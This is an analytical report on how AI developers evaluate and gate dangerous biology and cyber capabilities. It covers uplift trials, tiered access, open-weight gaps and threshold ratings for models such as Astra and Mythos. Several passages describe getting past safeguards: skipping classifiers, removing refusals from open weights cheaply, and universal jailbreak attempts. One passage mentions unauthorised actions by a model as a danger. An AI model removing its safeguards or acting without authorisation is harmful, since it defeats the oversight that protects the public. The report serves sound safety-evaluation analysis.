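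Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was slightly larger and statistically significant. The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

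The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. There were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer deciding whether its model gives novices "meaningful" help could use that range to support either answer.

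The conditions also differed from a real attempt. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials or combine the tasks into one continuous process, all of which would make a real project harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during sessions. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), points out that such a trial measures a model and its users together, so it may understate what the model could do for skilled users.

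Smaller laboratory trials haven't settled whether AI helps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. Anthropic ran one with eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped. The other had ten participants, and its results favoured the AI group but were too few to support a conclusion.

AISI reached a more worrying conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies showed that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that models were much better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. The UK government said such laboratory work would previously have been out of reach for non-experts.

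The two findings may be compatible. The claim that novices "can succeed" requires only that some do, and a few of Hong's participants succeeded too, including five who had no AI. To show that the model made novices more likely to succeed, the institute would need to compare success rates with and without it, and neither summary gives those rates for the hard laboratory tasks. The tasks and models may also have differed.

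Novices have gained far more on work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with Hong's, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

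### Why expert answers don't make an expert

Biology tests for AI usually contain questions that experts wrote in technical language, with the relevant details included. Novices have to supply those details themselves. Hong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a sick cell culture might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But using the models more didn't predict success, so encouraging people to ask more questions might not have helped. Some knowledge is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

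Medicine has a similar gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of written cases. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people without AI. The task required no laboratory skill, so most of the difference must have come from how people described the cases and what they did with the answers.

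Bad advice was part of the problem in Hong's trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. They found in the notebooks that many people had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. The original count had made this look like a failure of practical skill, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones but only 12 made the correct DNA. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the practical work was as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent.

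Choosing the pieces was a purely computational step that a good enough model could do for the user. If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But it shows how a more accurate model could double novices' success without improving their practical skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They therefore expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

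No trial of the same size has tested 2026 models. The first trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four frontier models while the participants were working. An author at METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. If a trial showed that a model's safeguards were too weak, the company selling the model could tighten them, but it couldn't do this for weights that people had already downloaded.

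An attack takes more than laboratory skill, so even a clear gain in skill might not raise the risk by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a survey that accompanied Hong's trial. Forecasters said they would associate a fivefold gain in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

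### Permission: one model, several levels of access

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small group of companies and agencies that defend computer systems. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos.

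The classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, but the tests didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers. Mythos answers offensive hacking requests, and Anthropic says it has the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model.

In a separate Anthropic test, people competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every such jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

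OpenAI has also separated access from capability. When it rated Astra Critical, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Its published exploit-writing scores apply to users with Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary subscribers are unlikely to match them. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

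| Form of the model | Who can use it | What the safeguards allow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Requests on cyber and most of biology and chemistry go to an older model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved cyber defenders | Cyber work |
| Fable 5 for biology, as planned in June 2026 | A small number of approved researchers | Biology and chemistry, but not restricted cyber work |
| Astra, standard access | The public | Refusals and monitoring for harmful cyber requests |
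| Astra, advanced cyber access | Testers first, then defenders in Daybreak Blue | Advanced defensive cyber work |

Anthropic has since made its vetting more systematic. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page about the model's latest version, says that security teams and life scientists can now apply to separate verification programmes. Government decisions also affect access. According to the same page, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it.

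A refusal rate doesn't directly show how hard the safeguards are to get past. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who made ten would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time with Astra and more than 99 percent of the time with Sol. The real figures are lower because OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model and watches for suspicious behaviour across conversations, so ten attempts may get an account blocked.

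Restricting access to a model also doesn't limit what the model might do by itself. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by Astra as a separate danger that exists during development, before anyone outside the company has access.

### Who should decide who gets access?

At present, developers mostly decide who may use a restricted ability. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators decide instead. They object that companies' thresholds specify what the developer must do as a model becomes more capable, but give little guidance on who may then use it. Their first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download. The second, for research and development, requires users to register and applies stricter controls to more capable models. The third covers models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations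 may use, for approved purposes and with full records.

Regulators would assign each system to a tier based on its general capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its intended use and safety record. They would use the highest tier that any one of these factors indicates, so a weak model that can acquire computing power and start copies of itself could be placed in the top tier. Evidence of good safeguards can widen access within a tier, but it can't move a highly capable model to a lower one.

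On a plain reading, that last rule would stop the public from using Fable, even for writing letters, because it has frontier-level abilities. The rule would apply even though Fable's classifiers block the dangerous subjects. Anthropic's approach restricts particular uses of a model and leaves the rest open. This preserves far more of the benefit but depends on classifiers that work. Toh and Jain's approach would still offer some protection if the classifiers failed, because the regulator would know who the users were.

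### Price: how fast the cost is falling

The price of using Anthropic's restricted cyber abilities fell by more than 60 percent between April and November 2026. Mythos 5 cost 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview two months earlier. Anthropic described Mythos 5's abilities as comparable to Mythos Preview's or somewhat stronger. Mythos 5.2 costs 8 dollars for input and 40 dollars for output. A job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost more than 60 dollars with Mythos Preview and 30 dollars with Mythos 5, and it costs 24 dollars with Mythos 5.2.

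Models became more capable as prices fell. On one of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to a less powerful class of models, also beat Mythos 5.1, scoring 67.6 percent without its safeguards. Strong hacking skills are therefore spreading to Anthropic's less powerful models.

These are prices per token, and newer models may also need fewer tokens for each attempt. OpenAI says Astra needs far fewer tokens than its predecessor to develop exploits.

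For now, the lower Mythos prices mostly benefit organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A 24-dollar job doesn't help a criminal if Anthropic won't run it. Price starts to matter to criminals once they can steal an account, bypass the classifiers or download an equally capable model.

### Downloadable weights

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used general benchmark scores to put the overall gap at about three months. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so the gap to AI companies' strongest internal models is probably longer.

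If the cyber gap stayed the same, an ability like the one OpenAI restricted in September 2026 would reach downloadable models around March or April 2027. This rough projection suggests that restricting access gives defenders months to prepare rather than years. During that time, they can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable one.

People can already download models that give expert-level answers in biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on a test of practical molecular biology. All 13 scored above 43 percent, while the median expert scored below 33 percent on questions matched to their own field. Reflection AI notes that these results don't show whether any of the models could help someone complete laboratory work. The main remaining barrier for people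 who download a model is their own skill.

Beam is free to download, but running it costs money. It has about 501 billion parameters, which take up around 250 gigabytes even when heavily compressed to half a byte each. That is far more than an ordinary home computer's graphics card can hold, so most users would have to rent a server or pay another company to run the model. This is still a much lower barrier than Anthropic's vetting, and renting a server doesn't involve a check on what the user plans to do.

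The safeguards on a downloaded model are easy to remove. Classifiers like Fable's are separate programs, so a user who has the weights can choose not to run them. The model's own refusals come from a late stage of training, and a little more training can remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing. In another, training on about a hundred examples was enough. Even harmless additional training can weaken refusals by accident.

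A developer's tests of an open-weight model describe only the version it published. Users can merge that version with other models, give it tools or build it into an agent, and then share the result. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests in its own conversational tests. That figure is useful for judging Beam as released, but not a version that someone has retrained. The developer can't withdraw or repair copies that people already have.

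Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may give more lasting protection, because a user would have to teach the model the missing knowledge as well as remove its refusals. Reflection AI filtered out duplicates, personal information and sexual content before training Beam, but says it will add filtering aimed at individual harms in future models.

### When other models already offer the same ability

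Some safety policies let a developer weaken its safeguards when another company has already released the same ability. The marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

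Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This rating means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the range of threats, compared with similar open-weight models. Beam came eighth of 13 models on the molecular biology test, so it is unlikely to give attackers knowledge that none of the others could.

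There is a good case for these clauses. If anyone can download a model that writes working exploits, a company that withholds the same ability from hospitals' security teams slows defenders without slowing attackers. It may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Another benefit of open models is that outside researchers can inspect them for weaknesses. A rule that ignored what was already available would give up these benefits for little or no reduction in risk.

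The objection is that developers can then use each release to justify the next. Imagine that a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous procedure without AI, and that each new downloadable model adds one percentage point. Every developer compares its model with the one before, finds a difference of one point and reasonably calls it immaterial. After ten releases the chance is 12 percent, six times the original, although no single model added much. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about moving baselines applies to this sequence.

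OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer slows the process but may not stop it. The condition is demanding if the other developer runs a hosted service with good filters, but almost any safeguard is stronger than those of an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove for 200 dollars. In that case, the only real limit is the requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

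Two models with the same test score may also differ in how many people can use them. Reflection AI says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing that many models of its class use to produce answers. If an equally capable model was already available, Beam would add no new capabilities, but it could let more people afford to use the existing ones. A marginal-risk assessment that compares only capabilities would not measure this difference. To support the claim that a release adds no risk, a developer would also have to compare what the models cost to run, how much skill they require and how easily users can remove their safeguards.

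## How did these distinctions decide the ratings of 2025 and 2026?

In two of the most important ratings of this period, developers tightened safeguards without publishing a success rate for the ability their threshold describes. Anthropic tightened safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026 after the model broke the defences of a few well-protected systems. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of two further thresholds, one for novel weapons and one for AI research. Most readings of the novel-weapons threshold support that judgment, but Anthropic could have reached the opposite judgment on AI research.

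### Claude Opus 4: could it help a novice?

Anthropic applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Opus 4. It had designed these for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company called the step "precautionary and provisional" because its models' knowledge of these subjects had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule out that level of risk.

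Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares eight developers' biology tests. Anthropic reported ten tests for Opus 4, including three uplift trials or red-team exercises, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI considers o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial. A model's rating may therefore depend partly on which company tests it.

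Several of the ten tests consisted of questions with fixed answers. These measure how often a model answers correctly, which is a kind of reliability, but not how much the model would help a novice. Epoch AI considers one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, much more informative than other common tests because it covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and leading models had already beaten them. Even so, Epoch AI finds high scores hard to interpret, because they could mean either that amateurs are becoming able to make a weapon or that the test leaves out the hard parts of making one.

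Anthropic's uplift trial came closer to the wording of the threshold. It was a written exercise in acquiring a biological weapon, and Anthropic compared the results with a baseline of 25 percent for people who had only the internet. The mark for "significant additional risk" was five times the baseline, and Epoch AI pointed out that this is 125 percent. If a perfect plan scores 100 percent, the largest possible uplift is fourfold and no model could reach the mark. The mark would make sense if scores could go above 100 percent, but Anthropic did not publish the range of scores or the grading rubric.

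A ratio of average scores also leaves out information that matters for the threshold. A group average of 50 percent could mean that everyone wrote half a usable plan, or that half the group wrote a complete one. The second result would be far more worrying, because half a plan does not produce a weapon. The ratio also depends on the comparison group's score. A score of 75 percent is a threefold uplift over a baseline of 25 percent, but fivefold over a baseline of 15 percent.

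Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. It based its best estimate on a probabilistic model and had funded longer studies of laboratory skill.

Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests from all developers did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests barely addressed the two obstacles that sceptics consider most important, hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Epoch AI thinks sceptics may overstate the first, since expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles, and points out that many people already have access to a laboratory. It called Anthropic's decision "largely justified" because the test results made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

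Under a rule that required evidence of harm, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 without the extra protections. The trial by Hong and colleagues appears to support such a release, since novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks. But the trial was too small to exclude a substantial benefit, so even this result would not have met Anthropic's burden of proof for releasing the model without them. Showing only that a novice can succeed with a model would not help, because some novices also succeeded without one, and the success rates need to be compared.

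### GPT-6 Astra: how many systems are "many"?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyber if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September it was confident enough to give Astra that rating.

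The most quoted evidence was Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so the benchmark tests whether it can exploit a flaw but not whether it can find one. It gets five attempts per flaw and full credit if any of them succeeds completely, so a perfect score doesn't require perfect reliability. A model with an independent 60 percent chance of complete success on each attempt would score 100 percent about two times in three.

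Astra may also have seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0 percent on the newer set and interprets the gap between its scores on the two sets as a sign that the original test is exhausted. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success, while the original benchmark combines five attempts and gives partial credit.

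During the second test, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits. This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit such flaws, but not of how often it would succeed, because OpenAI doesn't say in how many attempts it could have found one.

Other tests covered many more targets. The table gives the results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

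| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws | 42.4%, according to noze | Lower | Breadth, but with known flaws |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse 262 program files without their source code | 99.2% at pass@4 | 68.7% at pass@4 | A supporting skill |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components, nearly all through unknown flaws | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Discovery across several kinds of software |
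| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | Breadth on real targets of varying difficulty |

The Sandbox Bench result is evidence about both breadth and unknown flaws, so it is closer to the threshold than the perfect score on ExploitBench. But its targets are components like those inside OpenAI's own systems, and the company does not rely on these components as its main line of defence, so ten successes there are not equivalent to successes against ten hardened critical systems.

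OpenAI's direct evidence on hardened targets came from attacks on a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defences in less than 12 hours. A strict reader could count the experts' request to adapt the browser attack as human intervention, although they specified only the target and not the method.

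OpenAI doesn't say how many hardened targets Astra tried, or how often it failed. Two successes in two tries would be much stronger evidence than two in fifty. If experts had picked two targets at random and Astra had succeeded on both, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it can break at least 22 percent of such systems, which would easily count as "many". Two successes in fifty would suggest that it can break about 4 percent.

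Results from the outside tester Irregular are a reason for caution. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also failed all seven challenges in the hardest group, though this is weak evidence because seven failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 35 percent. The test conditions also differed. For example, Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let it use the web.

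On a strict reading of the first condition, OpenAI's published evidence in September showed a few successes on hardened systems and many on easier ones. "Many hardened critical systems" was an inference from these two results, and a fairly good one, because widely used browsers and operating systems are among the better-defended targets, and a model that can break them can probably break others. The strict reading would have left Astra at "cannot rule out", where it had been since August. OpenAI had already tightened its controls by then, so the practical difference would have been small.

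One of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios also weakens the case for counting how many systems a model can break. In that scenario, an attack spreads by itself through a widely used system, so a single working exploit could cause more harm than exploits for fifty obscure programs. The number of people who depend on each system then matters more than the number of systems.

The second condition doesn't require many targets. The best evidence for it in September was another of Irregular's tests, in which Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once. This shows that the model can complete a long operation, but OpenAI does not describe the targets as hardened or the strategies as new. AISI, the British institute, provided stronger evidence three months later.

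### From three runs in ten to every run

AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. In April 2026, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

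AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. This conclusion is about whether the model can carry out such attacks at all, so three successes in ten attempts are enough to support it. AISI did not extend the conclusion to well-defended systems. The test range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

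A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the same range in six of ten attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

AISI had meanwhile built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted weakness, and that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

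The last column of the table shows the true success rates that are compatible with each result, at 95 percent confidence.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
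| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap of three successes or more could appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The Astra results are much clearer and establish reliability under the test conditions, on a harder range than the one Mythos Preview sometimes failed.

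Costs also fell. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, compared with 42.6 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest of the twelve runs took the five hours in the headline and cost about 50 dollars, but an attacker planning a single operation should expect something closer to the median. Because all twelve runs succeeded, that attacker would also pay for only about one run per success, whereas a model with a 30 percent success rate would need more than three on average.

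The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its figures don't measure what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

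The most important limit is probably that Zero Energy had no team to notice an intruder and respond. It had only automatic security controls, so a model could make mistakes for fifteen hours without consequences. Irregular's short challenges suggest that this matters, because Astra's average success rate was 100 percent in simulated network attacks but only 52 percent in avoiding detection. If an attack had to get past an alert defender five times, with a 52 percent chance each time, it would succeed about 4 percent of the time. Scores on short challenges don't translate directly into such chances, but the example shows how a model could succeed in every run at AISI and still fail in most attacks on a defended company.

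AISI considers its result evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating. According to Thesis9, the result applies particularly to the second condition, because the models planned and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. One network is enough to meet that condition, and the models' perfect record would satisfy a reader who also required reliability. A reader could still object that an attack that starts from a foothold isn't end-to-end. AISI plans to test this separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

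GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also suggests that the line between High and Critical reflects a real difference in ability. But Thesis9 notes that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Sol's failures don't show the limit of its abilities either.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: good assistance, poor judgment

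Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, covers models that can replace rare experts in work on novel weapons. In November 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the previous two months. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from Mythos 5.2's system card.

Each participant used the model on one of two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario.

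Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that people worked about seven times as fast. That would nearly meet a threshold based only on making experts much faster. But CB-2 requires more than speed, and the reports were not good enough to show it. No report so far, from an expert team or anyone else, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The highest score was 3, so even someone able to pick the best report would not have found a workable plan. This is evidence about whether the model can produce such a plan at all. If scores had ranged from 1 to 9, Anthropic could have said that the model sometimes produced a workable plan, but too rarely. The sample was small, though. If each of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario had written a separate report and none was feasible, the true rate of feasible reports could still be as high as 17 percent. Some worked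 in teams, so there were probably fewer reports, which would raise that limit.

The weaknesses described in the system card are closer to unreliability. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited research that was only loosely relevant, treated small variations on existing work as new, and misjudged which technical details were important. The subtlety of these mistakes matters as much as their frequency, because users may not notice them. An expert can still benefit from a model that proposes twenty ideas and can't tell which is best, but the model is much less useful to a group that wants it because they have no such expert.

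Whether these faults rule out CB-2 therefore depends on the user. They are a strong argument that Mythos 5.2 can't replace rare talent, which is what the threshold concerns, but a weaker one that it wouldn't help people who already have that talent. Expert teams took part but produced nothing that scored above 3, which suggests that their own judgment did not fully make up for the model's poor judgment. However, they had only 16 hours, while a state laboratory would have months.

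Participants also reported serious practical problems with the software around the model. Anthropic does not necessarily attribute these problems to the model itself. A better interface could therefore raise the scores without new training, and a rating that relies on low scores should allow for that.

Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but not with the method. He argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". The system card doesn't make clear which higher score would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the failures that hold these models back, and doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal the change in advance. This is a serious objection to using a model's poor judgment as evidence for its rating. If the model already has the knowledge and is only weak at selecting ideas, a better way of checking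 ideas could make the same model much more dangerous.

OpenAI's biology tests for Astra address part of the complaint, because OpenAI published provisional marks for its Critical threshold. In one test, Astra had to predict how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein, and it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. In another, it had to predict whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. It scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, against a mark of 0.600. Astra missed the marks in all four current tests.

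These scores mainly measure reliability, because they are based on how accurate the predictions are over many cases. OpenAI set most of the marks after discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult. A score with a mark is still more informative than a judgment without one, because readers can see how far the model was from the mark.

An average can hide a single worrying result, as happened in one of Astra's outside tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested how well models could evade a biosecurity screen. Without its refusals, Astra averaged 0.728, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. But one of Astra's answers was the first that SecureBio had ever given full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that answer's efficiency and reliability, so they could not say whether it would work in practice.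 If a single success were enough to meet the threshold, this answer would matter more than the average. OpenAI did not treat it as enough for a Critical rating, which is reasonable while nobody knows whether the answer is a success.

### Mythos 5.2 and AI research: is 1.9 close enough to 2?

Anthropic's AI research threshold is met if AI could compress two years of progress into one, which no single achievement can show. Astra's results illustrate the difficulty, although OpenAI's thresholds are different. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports a score of 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which is still below its provisional mark for High.

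Even a perfect score would not mean that AI doubles the pace of research. If debugging took up a fifth of a team's time and a model removed 78 percent of that work, the team would work about 1.2 times as fast. Removing all of it would raise that to only 1.25 times. To double the team's pace, AI would have to save half of the total research time, including time spent waiting for experiments.

Astra also beat its predecessor at tuning the training of a small language model on one chip. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra can design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's frontier models. A company could have dozens of such results and still not know how fast its research was moving.

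Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless judged a few days later that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz had accepted the weapons rating, but he rejected this one.

At a steady factor of 1.9, two years of progress would take a year and 19 days. At a factor of 3, it would take eight months. Taken literally, the central estimate falls just short of the threshold, but the uncertainty around it is many times larger than the gap. Under the burden of proof that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, the company would have had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, because a factor that might be as high as 3 would not rule out a doubling.

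The estimate covers Anthropic as a whole in October, with the models its staff were using then, so it doesn't isolate what Mythos 5.2 can do. Because it was measured at one time, it also doesn't show that the company could keep up the pace for a year. And if it mainly reflects how much work researchers get done, overall progress may have sped up by less. In April, Anthropic chose the definition based on overall progress, and its rating is defensible under that definition. But the margin is small enough that the next model could remove it, and so could better tools or working habits alone.

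The same factor of 1.9 would lead to different ratings under Google's and OpenAI's thresholds. Google's first AI research level requires only that a model has already helped make progress substantially faster than in the past, so nearly doubling the pace would probably qualify. OpenAI's Critical level requires either research that runs five times as fast for several months or a superhuman research agent. A factor of 1.9 would be far below the first condition, and the company would have to judge the second separately.

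## Which kind of threshold should trigger which safeguard?

Developers should require less evidence before using a safeguard the less burdensome it is and the harder it is to add later. Developers should protect a model's weights and limit its internal use as soon as they can't rule out a dangerous ability, because they can't recall a stolen copy or undo what an escaped model has done. If they still control the model, they can adjust filters and vetting as they learn how reliable the ability is and who wants it. Some researchers would instead set a limit on risk and derive capability thresholds from it. That would take into account whether an ability exists, how reliable it is and how accessible it is, but current risk estimates are too rough to settle most cases on their own.

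### Acting on the first success

The main argument for a trigger based on existence is that it leaves time to prepare, since occasional success usually comes before dependable success. Suppose better security takes six months to build, and a dependable version of the model arrives three months after the first success. A developer that starts work at the first success will finish three months late, and one that waits for dependable success will finish six months late.

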